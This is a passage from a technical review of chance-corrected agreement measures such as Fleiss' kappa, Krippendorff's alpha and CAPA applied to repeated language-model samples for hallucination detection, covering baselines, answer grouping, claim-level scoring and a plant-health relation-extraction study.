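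Assuming that raters choose uniformly at random can greatly underestimate chance agreement. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had models choose the most important fifth of the sentences in each of 120 web documents. Two models choosing uniformly at random would share 20% of their sentences, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 62.3%. However, two raters that both favour early, short sentences will overlap for that reason alone. Nakayashiki and Watanabe therefore replaced each chosen sentence with a random one of similar position and length, which gave an expected overlap of 42.0%. The two models' agreement was 20.3 percentage points above this baseline, less than half the 42.3-point difference from the uniform baseline.

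Their first two versions of the baseline were wrong. In one, two replacements could land on the same sentence, which shrank the sets and made the expected overlap too low. They noticed because a simple truncation method appeared to agree with random selection more than chance would predict, which is impossible on average. After they fixed the error, every comparison with random selection came within 0.006 of zero. A baseline for repeated samples should pass a similar test, in which a simulated model that ignores the questions scores zero on average.

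### Pooling by question type

A model's answers to similar questions reveal its general preferences, so one can pool labels separately for yes/no questions, dates, countries and so on, and use each pool's P_e for the questions in it. If a model answers "yes" to 95% of yes/no questions, chance agreement for those questions is 0.905, compared with 0.5 for an even split. *RedactionBench* (2026) uses pooled expected disagreement for this reason. Most words in a document need no redaction, so a labeller who always chose "safe text" would have high raw agreement without identifying anything sensitive.

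By derivation 2, this cannot change the order of questions within a type. It only moves whole types relative to each other, possibly in the wrong direction, because a label may be common because it is usually correct. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three models each classified the relations in arguments three times. One relation, inference, dominated legal and everyday arguments, which lowered alpha in these genres even though raw agreement was highest there, so alpha alone would have made the most repeatable labels look the least reliable.

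The size of the pool also matters. Li and colleagues criticize a version of alpha that pools annotations from diverse texts, because it cannot distinguish tasks with different levels of chance agreement. Narrower pools separate the tasks better but contain fewer labels, and the narrowest pool is a single question, which derivation 1 rules out.

Multiple-choice questions pose a further difficulty because the letters are not real categories. Goel and colleagues point out that anyone can reorder the options, so the share of answers that are "A" doesn't reflect their content. It can still reveal a preference for a position, which Ding found to explain part of the agreement among samples on GPQA. Even a clear position bias makes little difference to the correction, although it can decide the answer to an individual question. If a model chose one of four letters only 15% of the time and the other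 three equally often, the pooled baseline would be 0.263 instead of 0.25.

### The model's answers with the question removed

Removing the question is the most literal way to find out what a model would answer if its labels did not depend on the question. To estimate chance agreement for a birthday, one could ask for the birthdays of invented people. For a yes/no question, one could keep the instructions and leave out the claim. If r_j is the share of label j among these answers, two of them match with probability Σr_j². A model that answered "yes" 90% of the time without seeing a claim would have a chance agreement of 0.82.

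This reference distribution can be estimated without knowing the correct answers, and it does not depend on how often "yes" is the correct answer in the dataset. It can also vary between questions of the same type if the prompt keeps the answer options or part of the wording. In the "DEEPSEEK" example, one could ask the model how many times an unspecified letter occurs in an unspecified word. If it still answered 2 or 3, the agreement among its original answers would look much less impressive.

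Kang and colleagues ran a related test on models that answer questions about images. When they withheld the image, accuracy fell to between 49% and 60%, with 50% expected from guessing, so the questions alone helped the models little. But a model with 50% accuracy can have any level of agreement across repeated answers, since it can give the same answer to a question every time and still be wrong on half the questions. A baseline for agreement would require repeated answers to each question without its image.

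In practice, it is hard to decide what to leave in the prompt. An invented name may suggest a nationality or a period, which changes the plausible dates. If too little is left, the output may be a refusal or a request for the missing question instead of a guess. The method also requires extra samples for every question or type of question.

### Giving more weight to rare labels

All the baselines so far treat agreement on "yes" and agreement on "no" alike. If a model says "yes" to almost everything, ten matching "no" answers seem more informative than ten matching "yes" answers. One can express this by asking how often the samples on question i would match a label drawn at random from the pool:

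e_i = Σ_j p_ij q_j,

where p_ij is the share of label j on question i and q_j is its share of the pool. The mean of e_i over all questions is Σq_j², which is Fleiss' P_e. This formula therefore distributes the usual chance agreement among the questions, with more going to those whose answers are common.

Dividing P_i − e_i by 1 − e_i would still give every unanimous answer a score of 1. Without the division, a unanimous answer scores higher when its label is rarer. If 90% of all labels are "yes", a unanimous "yes" gets 0.1 and a unanimous "no" gets 0.9.

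Two hypothetical models illustrate the danger. Each judges 100 claims, says "yes" to 90 and "no" to 10, and always gives the same answer when asked about the same claim again.

- For the first model, 50 of the claims are true. It says "yes" to all of these and to 40 of the false ones. All of its errors are "yes" answers, and weighting by rarity raises the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.58.
- For the second, 95 of the claims are true. It says "no" to the five false ones and to five true ones. All of its errors are "no" answers, and the AUROC falls from 0.50 to 0.03.

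The two tables of samples are identical, so a reader would need to know how many of the claims are true to tell whether a rare answer deserves more trust or less.

### Baselines that use correct answers or other models

Researchers who compare different models often have an answer key, which allows other definitions of chance. Goel and colleagues argue that two accurate models will agree often merely because both are right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy, for example, are both right on 81% of questions. Their coefficient, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), has the usual form but takes chance agreement from accuracy:

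P_e = a_1 a_2 + (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2) / (k − 1).

Here a_1 and a_2 are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The first term is the probability that both are right. The second is the probability that both choose the same wrong option, if wrong answers are spread evenly over the k − 1 possibilities. Observed agreement is the average probability that one answer from each model would match.

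Setting a_1 equal to a_2 applies the formula to two samples from one model. If the model is only as accurate as guessing (a = 1/k), P_e is 1/k. If it is 70% accurate on four-option questions, P_e is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. If such a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question and spreads its errors evenly across the wrong options, its samples agree 52% of the time and its score is 0. If it is instead always right on 70% of the questions and always gives the same wrong answer on each of the rest, its score is 1.

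A high CAPA score therefore means that the model keeps making the same errors on the same questions. That is useful to know before taking a majority vote, but it is nearly the opposite of what an error detector needs. A detector relies on right answers agreeing more than wrong ones, and CAPA subtracts the agreement that comes from being right.

CAPA's assumption about wrong answers is also questionable, since models choose some wrong options more often than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured this by having 38 models answer each benchmark question five times. For each pair of models, they took the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same question and calculated how often two of those answers matched. Wrong answers from different models matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if spread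 evenly across the wrong options. As a result, CAPA gave higher scores than their own measure for the same pairs. They also calculated a baseline pooled over the population, but kept it only as a negative control because it does not account for which question the models were answering.

Derivation 1 doesn't apply when the labels come from other models, because the baseline is then specific to a question but doesn't come from the samples under test. But Tieman and Markou need the answer key to identify the wrong answers. Without a key, the baseline would include correct answers and would be highest on easy questions. If other models' answers to an easy question match 95% of the time and the tested model's samples match 80% of the time, the corrected score is −3. On a hard question where the other models' answers rarely match, the same 80% would score close to 0.8, so the correction would flag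 the easy question and not the hard one. Comparing the model's samples directly with the other models' answers, as Hamidieh and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

### The guesser and the yes-sayer

Subtracting chance agreement might be a mistake even when the baseline is measured perfectly. If a model guesses evenly among k options, two of its samples match with probability 1/k, and each is right with probability 1/k. The model is wrong 50% of the time with two options and 90% of the time with ten, and raw agreement falls accordingly from 0.5 to 0.1. Chance correction sets the score to 0 in both cases, which hides the difference in error rate.

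The same holds for any calibrated model, not only one that is purely guessing. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with probability p are right a fraction p of the time. A sample from such a model has label j with probability p_j, and that label is right with probability p_j, so the sample is right with probability Σp_j². Two samples also match with probability Σp_j². Pairwise dispersion, the probability that two samples differ, therefore equals the expected error rate and needs no correction for chance.

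Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, proved the corresponding theorem for classifiers trained with some randomness. They also trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random starting points or data orders. The error rate on new images was typically 1 to 1.3 times the rate at which the two classifiers disagreed, even when more than half of the answers were wrong. However, they compared separately trained networks, and they cite evidence that groups of such networks tend to be calibrated while individual networks are usually overconfident.

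Agreement among samples from one language model can far exceed the model's accuracy. In Ding's study, the majority answer's average share of GPT-4.1's samples was 0.89 on GPQA's four-option questions, but that answer was right only 48% of the time. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are integers from 0 to 999, the share was 0.46 and the majority was right 17% of the time. Raw agreement overstated accuracy on both benchmarks, but it ranked them correctly for all four combinations of model and prompting method that Ding tested. Correcting the GPQA share for chance agreement among four options lowers it only to 0.85. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that the share of matching samples tracks accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset, although the share is not a probability of being right.

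Unlike the guesser, a model that says "yes" to every claim has perfect raw agreement, but if half of the claims are false, half of its answers are wrong. The table includes a slightly less extreme model that says "yes" 95% of the time regardless of the claim. The pooled column uses labels only from questions of the same type.

| Model | Raw agreement | Corrected by 1/k | Corrected by pooled labels | Accuracy |
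|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly, two options | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Guesses evenly, ten options | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Says "yes" 95% of the time, 50% of claims true | 0.905 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Says "yes" 95% of the time, 95% of claims true | 0.905 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.905 |

Raw agreement equals accuracy in every row except the third, where the model's rate of "yes" answers differs from the share of true claims. Pooled correction correctly shows that the four models' answers do not depend on the questions, but it does not measure how often those answers are wrong.

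Two invented datasets show how chance correction affects the AUROC, assuming enough samples to measure agreement exactly. In the first, half of the questions are yes/no and half have ten options. In each group, the model always answers half of the questions correctly and picks uniformly at random among the options for the rest. Raw agreement gives an AUROC of 0.94. Correction by either baseline lowers it to 0.88, because it gives the ten-option guesses the same score as the yes/no guesses, which are much more likely to be right.

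In the second dataset, half of the questions are claims that the yes-sayer answers regardless of content, and half of those claims are true. The rest are open questions, each of which the model answers correctly in 80% of samples, with scattered errors in the others. Raw agreement is 0.905 on the claims and 0.64 on the open questions, so the claims rank as safer, and the AUROC is 0.34. Correcting with the 1/k baseline does not change the order. Pooling by question type lowers the corrected agreement on the claims to 0 and raises the AUROC to 0.66.

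With only a few samples, answers can match by luck, which gives some further reason to correct for chance. Suppose the model in the first dataset answers each question just twice. When the two samples match, the answer is wrong 17% of the time on yes/no questions but only 8% of the time on ten-option questions, because yes/no guesses match by luck more often. Chance correction is meant to account for this difference, but the formula gives both cases a score of 1. When the samples differ, the model must be guessing, and a given sample is wrong 50% of the time with two options and 90% with ten. The correction gives −1 to the yes/no questions and −0.11 to the others, so it ranks the yes/no answers as more doubtful even though they are more likely to be right. Overall, the correction lowers the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.79.

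Whether correction helps thus depends on how a model's preferences relate to the truth, which can't be determined from the samples alone. A reference distribution built from those samples also can't identify the questions on which the most common answer is wrong. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that on 6.6% of all problems in each of two settings, a model gave the correct answer at least once but gave a particular wrong answer more often. Swapping the right and wrong labels on such a problem would not change any agreement score.

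A developer who has correct answers for some of the questions can replace a theory of chance with measurement. For each type of question, the developer measures how often answers are right at each level of raw agreement and uses that accuracy as the score. This would rank the ten-option guesses below the yes/no guesses. It would also detect a model that always says yes, because its accuracy on a balanced set of claims stays at 50% however well its samples agree.

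## How the choice of labels changes the score

Counting matching pairs among a model's free-text answers requires first deciding whether "1932" and "12 May 1932" are the same answer. This decision can affect the result as much as the choice of coefficient. It can also change how questions rank, which a pooled correction for chance cannot do.

### Labels from fine to coarse

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a bridge opened. It answers "12 May 1932" three times, "May 12, 1932" twice, "1932" twice, "June 1932" once and "1934" twice. The bridge opened in 1931.

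| Labels | Split of the ten samples | Observed agreement | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.13 | 1.56 |
| Meaning group | 5, 2, 2, 1 | 0.27 | 1.22 |
| Year | 8, 2 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Right or wrong | 10 | 1.00 | 0 |

Each row merges some labels from the row above. Merging cannot lower raw agreement, because two samples that shared a label before the merge still share one afterwards. It also cannot raise entropy. Two labels with shares p and q contribute −p ln p − q ln q to the entropy when separate and −(p + q) ln(p + q) when merged. The merged contribution is smaller because ln(p + q) is closer to zero than either ln p or ln q.

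When the labels are exact strings, every rewording counts as a disagreement. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) removes some of these false disagreements by ignoring capital letters, punctuation and articles in short answers. Grouping answers by meaning, using the entailment procedure described earlier, also merges the two ways of writing 12 May but keeps "1932" separate, because a year does not entail a day.

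Multiple-choice questions come with labels, so nobody has to group the answers. But the options can hide variation. A model that would have written four different wrong answers may choose the same option each time because only one is close to any of them. Each letter also has to stand for the same content in every sample. Chejarla sometimes reverses the order of the options as a check, and maps the chosen letter back to the original order before comparing answers.

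Right and wrong are the coarsest useful labels, and they require an answer key. They can be used to check whether a model's test results are repeatable, but not to detect confabulation. All wrong answers get the same label, so ten samples that each gave a different invented birthday would count as perfect agreement.

### Why merging can raise or lower kappa

Merging labels raises chance agreement as well as observed agreement, so Fleiss' kappa does not follow the same rule. The two examples below use ten samples per question.

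In the first example, a model answers one question with "Paris" five times and "Paris, France" five times, and another with "Rome" ten times. In the second, it answers three multiple-choice questions ten times each. It always chooses A on one question and B on another, and on the last it chooses A five times and C five times.

| Example | Labels | P_o | P_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | "Paris" and "Paris, France" separate | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
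| Capitals | "Paris" and "Paris, France" merged | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Letters | A and B separate | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Letters | A and B merged | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Merging the two forms of "Paris" removes a disagreement that was only about wording. Merging A and B removes no disagreement, since no question has samples with both labels, but it does remove the difference between the first two questions. The merged label covers 25 of the 30 samples, so random matches become much more likely and kappa falls by more than half.

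A short calculation gives the general condition. Let a be the share of same-question pairs that split between the two labels, averaged over questions. Merging raises P_o by a. It raises P_e by b = 2q_jq_k, where q_j and q_k are the labels' shares of the whole table. Since kappa is 1 − (1 − P_o)/(1 − P_e), it rises exactly when

a/b > 1 − kappa,

with kappa taken before the merger. In the first example, a/b is 0.278/0.125, or 2.2, well above 0.44. In the second, a is 0. Merging therefore raises kappa if samples often mix up the two labels on the same question, and lowers it if the labels mainly distinguish one question from another.

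Human labels show the same effect. In *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), annotators classified sentences written by GPT-3 as accurate, containing a minor inaccuracy or containing a major one. For 201 sentences with two annotators, Cohen's kappa was 0.595 with three labels. Merging the two kinds of inaccuracy raised it to 0.748, so the same judgements looked considerably more reliable. By the same condition, with Cohen's version of b, the annotators must have split between "minor" and "major" at more than 40% of the rate expected by chance.

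Kappa calculated from meaning groups also depends on whether groups on different questions share a label. Software usually groups the answers to each question separately and numbers the groups. Suppose each of 100 open questions has eight samples in one group and two in another, with no answers in common between questions. If every group has its own label, P_e is 0.007 and kappa is 0.64. If the analyst uses the group numbers as labels, so that the larger group is always "1", 100 unrelated answers share that label. P_e then rises to 0.68 and kappa falls to −0.11, even though the answers are the same.

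These changes in kappa do not always affect error detection. Merging A and B leaves every question's raw agreement unchanged, so with a pooled baseline the AUROC stays the same even though kappa halves. But merging the two forms of "Paris" raises the raw agreement on that question from 0.44 to 1, which ranks it above every question with any disagreement.

### Grouping errors

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that automatic grouping can split paraphrases into separate groups, which creates false disagreement, or put different answers in the same group, which hides real disagreement.

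*SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of splitting in which six answers to a question about the third planet from the sun name Earth three times, Saturn twice and Mars once. Grouping by two-way entailment produced five groups instead of three. For instance, "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" entails "The answer is Saturn", but not the reverse, because the shorter answer does not mention Earth. Going from three groups to five lowers observed agreement from 0.27 to 0.07 and raises entropy from 1.01 to 1.56 nats.

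Entailment grouping works better on short factual answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that the grouping was 94% accurate, based on a language model's checks that people then reviewed. Most of the errors were long refusals that had the same meaning but were put in separate groups because they were worded differently.

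Correcting that error may make detection worse. If all ten samples are differently worded admissions that the model does not know, splitting them into separate labels gives the question a high uncertainty score, while grouping them correctly gives it perfect agreement. A system for finding unreliable answers should therefore handle refusals separately. It could flag them directly or treat them as missing labels, which Krippendorff's alpha allows.

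*Calibrated?* (2026) notes that answers to an open medical question can have several valid groupings, depending on the level of abstraction. It instructs its grouping model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs or drug classes. Ibuprofen and naproxen are different drugs of the same class, so both instructions apply. If ten samples split evenly between them, observed agreement is 0.44 when the two drugs are separated and 1 when they are grouped. The better choice depends on whether mistaking one drug for the other would matter to the person asking.

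### How much the grouping affects detection

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, compared semantic entropy under two methods of grouping answers. One was the usual entailment grouping. The other merged identical strings, then answers with very similar embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), then answers that an entailment model rated as close enough. Finally, it split or merged borderline cases if this made the groups more coherent. They tested both methods on 500 questions each from the SQuAD and TriviaQA datasets, and ran the SQuAD questions with and without the passage that contains the answer.

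| Questions | Model | AUROC, entailment grouping | AUROC, combined grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with passage | Llama 3 8B | 0.614 | 0.730 |
| SQuAD with passage | Qwen3 14B | 0.533 | 0.706 |
| SQuAD without passage | Llama 3 8B | 0.766 | 0.800 |
| SQuAD without passage | Qwen3 14B | 0.669 | 0.701 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.828 | 0.870 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 14B | 0.817 | 0.833 |

The new grouping raised AUROC in all six cases. The largest gains are less reliable because the models rarely hallucinated when they had the passage, so those AUROCs depend on few errors. The smaller gains, of 0.016 to 0.042, are still large enough to matter when researchers compare uncertainty scores. A method with its own grouping step may beat semantic entropy because of the grouping alone.

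Grouping answers by entailment instead of exact match can lower the score. Chejarla tested eight models on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, comparing answers first by lightly normalized exact match and then by entailment. Entailment lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 0.011 to 0.026. In a check of 200 merged pairs, 8% clearly should not have been merged. Chejarla did not measure how much of the drop these mergers caused, and limits the conclusion to the small entailment model used. A plausible explanation is that short answers contain few paraphrases, so entailment had few wrongly separated answers to merge and added some false mergers.

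Grouping by embeddings requires a similarity threshold. Abdaljalil and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.70 to 0.95 on answers from Llama 2 13B, and AUROC rose with the threshold on all four of their datasets. They also tested higher thresholds on TriviaQA, where AUROC fell because the stricter rule separated paraphrases. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, used a threshold of 0.75 with a different embedding model and answers in five languages. They chose it after native speakers examined the groups. Embedding models distribute similarity scores differently, so a threshold that suits one may be far too strict or too loose for another.

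Researchers also have to label each answer right or wrong, and errors in these labels affect the AUROC. Abdaljalil and colleagues counted an answer as right if its embedding had a similarity above 0.95 to that of the reference answer, using the same embedding model and threshold as for grouping. If two phrasings of a right answer fall below that threshold, the samples look scattered and the answer may also be marked wrong. The uncertainty score then appears to detect an error that doesn't exist. Their method had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for every model and dataset they report in full, but using the same embedding model and threshold for both steps may account for part of the difference.

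Datta and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. In their manual check, this rule was correct more than 95% of the time for English and more than 88% for the other languages. If half of the answers are wrong and grading errors are random, an error rate of e multiplies the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2e. With an error rate of 12%, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.73, so a difference of this size between two studies may come from grading alone.

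### Claims as units in long answers

Ten biographies of the same person will rarely have the same meaning, so we learn little from grouping complete answers by meaning. Manakul and colleagues instead checked one answer sentence by sentence against other samples. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people and concepts at temperature 0, and drew 20 more samples for each at temperature 1.

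The most successful version used a language model to label whether each sample supported each sentence. "Yes" counted as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's hallucination score was the mean over the samples. The area under the precision–recall curve measured how well the scores picked out accurate sentences. Random scores would get 27 out of 100, because 27% of the sentences were accurate. GPT-3's average token probabilities got 54, and the hallucination score got 67.

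Later methods mostly divide the answer into claims, because one sentence can combine a true statement with a false one. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared many such methods and found that claims generally worked better than sentences. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) divides text further into facts with a subject, a relation and an object, so its results depend on how strictly the extracted relations have to match.

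In the terms of a reliability study, each claim is a unit and each of the other samples is a rater. The labels are "supported", "contradicted" and "not mentioned". Unlike meaning groups, they are fixed in advance, as they would be for human raters. But agreement between these raters does not measure confidence in the claim. If all ten samples contradict it, observed agreement is perfect, and the claim would count the same in Fleiss' kappa as one that all ten support. A detector must distinguish these two cases, so these methods use some form of the share of samples that support the claim.

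It is less obvious how to count samples that do not mention the claim. A short biography may leave out someone's school without casting doubt on it, so an omission does not contradict the claim, but it does not support it either. Bouchard and colleagues define three scores that treat omissions differently. The table applies simplified versions, with definite verdicts instead of probabilities, to three invented claims and ten samples.

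| Claim | Supported | Contradicted | Not mentioned | Share that support it | Share that do not contradict it | Support among samples that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed date | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Minor detail | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unique detail | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | undefined |

The share of support ranks the disputed date as safest, while the other two scores rank the minor detail as safest. The model could have invented the minor detail in a single sample, but the detail still gets a perfect score if samples that omit it count as agreeing. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) uses this version to estimate a model's confidence in each sentence, by subtracting the share of contradicting samples from 1.

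The version in the last column, when it uses probabilities, still gives some weight to samples that don't address the claim. Manakul and colleagues also tested an entailment classifier that gives probabilities for "entails", "contradicts" and "neutral". They dropped the neutral probability and rescaled the other two. Suppose a sample doesn't address a claim, and the classifier gives it 0.98 for neutral, 0.015 for entailment and 0.005 for contradiction. After rescaling, the sample counts as 75% support. With the two small numbers swapped, it would count as 25%. Tiny differences between near-zero probabilities therefore determine whether such a sample counts for or against the claim.

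Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, try to distinguish two reasons for a neutral verdict. They compare the average probabilities of entailment and contradiction when the other samples are mostly neutral about a sentence. If the two differ by more than 0.1, they split the sentence into smaller facts and check each one. Otherwise they treat the sentence as irrelevant and leave it out. Giving all such sentences an uncertainty of 0.5 worked less well, as did giving the neutral probability half weight everywhere. However, their rule for omitting sentences would also remove an invented detail that no other sample mentions.

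In experiments by Bouchard and colleagues, checking whether each full sample entails a claim worked as well as or better than more complicated ways of scoring claims. One of the alternatives links each claim to every sample that entails it and measures how central the claim is in the resulting network. *SeSE* (2025) uses the same kind of network and assigns lower uncertainty to claims in densely connected regions. Such a network doesn't distinguish samples that contradict a claim from samples that don't mention it, because neither is linked to the claim.

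Samples of long answers can also agree on a claim for the wrong reason. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a biography to fit. Several samples contained similar stories, but the model gave inconsistent answers when asked only about the profession. The paper's method therefore turns each claim into up to three short questions, has the model answer them without the biography, and combines the results with the share of samples that support the claim.

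Fan and colleagues tested six models with five long samples per topic. On biographies, the share of support alone had an average AUROC of 0.833, and adding the questions raised it to 0.864. On a broader set of topics, it rose from 0.723 to 0.740. Separate questions also reduce the problem of silence, because each sample has to address the claim. But their method used about 47% more tokens than one based on a network of claims and samples.

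### Graded distances for numbers, dates and ordered scales

Krippendorff's alpha can use the distance between two answers instead of whether they are the same. Suppose ten samples split evenly between 1931 and 1932 for the date of one event, and between 1780 and 1800 for another. If all different years count as equally different, the two questions have the same score. If disagreement is measured by the squared difference in years, the second question has 400 times as much disagreement as the first.

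| | Same or different | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance on the 1931/1932 question | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Mean distance on the 1780/1800 question | 0.56 | 222 |
| Expected distance over all 20 answers | 0.79 | 10,644 |
| Alpha | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Distances rank the questions sensibly, since a model whose answers differ by 20 years has probably learned the date less well than one whose answers differ by a single year. But the alpha of 0.99 mostly reflects the gap of more than a century between the two events, rather than how reliable the dates are. Even the second question on its own scores 1 − 222/10,644, or 0.98. For error detection, the distance should reflect what counts as a mistake. For example, dividing the difference in years by ten and capping the result at 1 would give mean distances of 0.06 and 0.56.

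Dates cause two further difficulties. Dates without years lie on a circular scale, so 31 December and 1 January are one day apart even though their positions in the year differ by 364. Krippendorff defines a separate distance for such scales. Dates can also lack a month or day. Chejarla's rule lets the missing part match anything, so "2000" matches both "1 January 2000" and "2 February 2000", which do not match each other.

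This makes grouping depend on the order of the samples. If "2000" comes first, both full dates join its group and all three samples agree. If "1 January 2000" comes first, "2000" joins it and "2 February 2000" starts a new group, so only one pair in three agrees. A mean over pairs avoids this, because two of the three pairs match in any order. Chejarla specified the date rule but did not test it on a dataset.

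Ordered scales, such as grades from 0 to 3, have no agreed distances between grades, so the step from 0 to 1 may mean more or less than the step from 2 to 3. Krippendorff's distance for such scales depends on how often each grade appears in the whole table. To compare two grades, one adds half the number of labels for each of them to the number of labels for any grades in between, and squares the total. If the table contains 10, 40, 40 and 10 labels for the grades 0 to 3, the distance from 0 to 1 is 25², or 625, and the distance from 1 to 2 is 40², or 1,600. Disagreements between two common grades therefore count more, and the distances change if the other answers in the dataset change.

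Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, argue that differences between grades are not comparable, and they avoid scores that subtract one grade from another. They had 14 models grade students' answers to 14 questions, grading each answer five times, and ranked 14 uncertainty scores by AUROC in each setting. Entropy over the grades had the best average rank, 4.7, followed by one minus the share of the most common grade, at 4.8. Entropy over meaning groups of the models' written reasons came last, at 10.0. Two gradings can give different reasons for the same grade, so labels based on the reasons may record disagreement that does not affect the grade.

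Entropy over the grades also ranked first on a measure of how well a score places large grading errors above small ones, even though it ignores the order of the grades. None of the 14 scores used that order, so the benchmark does not show whether alpha's distance for ordered scales would have done better.

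## Studies that relate kappa and alpha across runs to accuracy

Several research groups have run models repeatedly, calculated kappa or alpha over the runs and compared the result with accuracy. Most compare whole models or whole sets of questions, which tests whether a model that repeats itself more is also right more often. Detecting hallucinations this way depends on whether a model's individual answers are more likely to be wrong when they change from run to run. Two models can have the same kappa and accuracy even if one makes most of its errors where its answers vary and the other where its answers never change.

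### Relations extracted from plant-health documents

Yao, Nédellec and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency–accuracy correlation in hard-prompted LLMs for entity and relation extraction*, treat each run as a rater and each extracted relation as a unit. Four models each read 165 documents about plant pests and diseases five times and listed relations such as "Japanese beetle, located in, Freiburg". For each document, the researchers marked every distinct relation found in any run as present or absent in each of the five runs, then calculated Fleiss' kappa from the marks. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted relations that are correct with the share of correct relations that the model found.

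| Model | Mean kappa | Mean F1 | Correlation across documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Kimi | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The last column gives Pearson correlations. All four are statistically significant, but kappa accounts for only 5% to 9% of the variation in F1 between documents. Rank correlations are similar or lower. Document length may partly explain even this weak relationship, since both kappa and accuracy tended to be lower for longer and more complex documents. DeepSeek-V3 was the most accurate model but ranked third in consistency. Yao and colleagues write that GPT-4o scored highest on both measures, but their table shows otherwise. They conclude that consistency alone is not a reliable proxy for accuracy in this task.

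However, the way they built the table distorts kappa. Suppose every relation in a document appears in only one of the five runs. The other four runs mark it absent, so 6 of the 10 pairs of runs match and observed agreement is 0.6. A fifth of all marks are "present", so chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.8², or 0.68, and kappa is −0.25. Kappa is also −0.25 if every relation appears in four of the five runs, because swapping "present" and "absent" doesn't change it. The invented documents below have 20 relations each.

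| Relations in the document | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 in one run | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| All 20 in four runs | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 19 in all five runs, 1 in four | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| 10 in all five runs, 10 in one | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| All 20 in all five runs | 1.00 | undefined |

The third document's runs are almost identical, yet its kappa is far lower than the fourth's, where half of the relations appear only once. This is the prevalence problem again. The table makes it worse because it only has rows for relations that at least one run extracted, so the runs can never agree that a relation is absent.

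A fixed list of labels avoids this restriction. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) calculates Fleiss' kappa for 11 kinds of distorted thinking. Each run marks each kind as present or absent, so all the runs can agree on "absent". Adding 80 more candidate relations that no run extracted would raise the fourth document's kappa from 0.58 to 0.81. But nobody can list every relation that a model might have extracted from a text, so the number of rows to add would be arbitrary.

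When all five runs are identical, kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. Yao and colleagues do not give a rule for this case in the article. Their p-values match a sample of 165 documents for every model, so they do not seem to have dropped any. Either no document had five identical sets of relations, or they gave such documents a value by a rule they do not state. The choice of value could change the correlations, because a 0 would put the most consistent documents at chance level and a 1 would put them at the top.

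The study's use of exact string matching for kappa may also weaken the link. A run that wrote "Popillia japonica" counted as extracting a different relation from one that wrote "Japanese beetle", although the accuracy measure accepted both names. Yao and colleagues did not merge synonyms for kappa because that would have required the answer key. When they stopped merging them for accuracy as well, F1 fell by 23 to 30 points and the correlations stayed between 0.17 and 0.30.

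They also set the temperature to 0.2 and top-p to 0.1, since higher values reduced consistency and accuracy in trials. With top-p at 0.1, the most likely token is the only candidate whenever its probability is at least 0.1. The runs were therefore close to greedy decoding, and much of the variation between them probably came from hardware and batching rather than the model's uncertainty.

The weak correlations are good evidence against using this kappa to identify reliable documents. They are much weaker evidence about single facts, because Yao and colleagues did not report whether relations found in only one run were wrong more often than relations found in all five. The team has published the corpus and the models' outputs, so other researchers could check this.

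### Six answers to each of 370,000 questions

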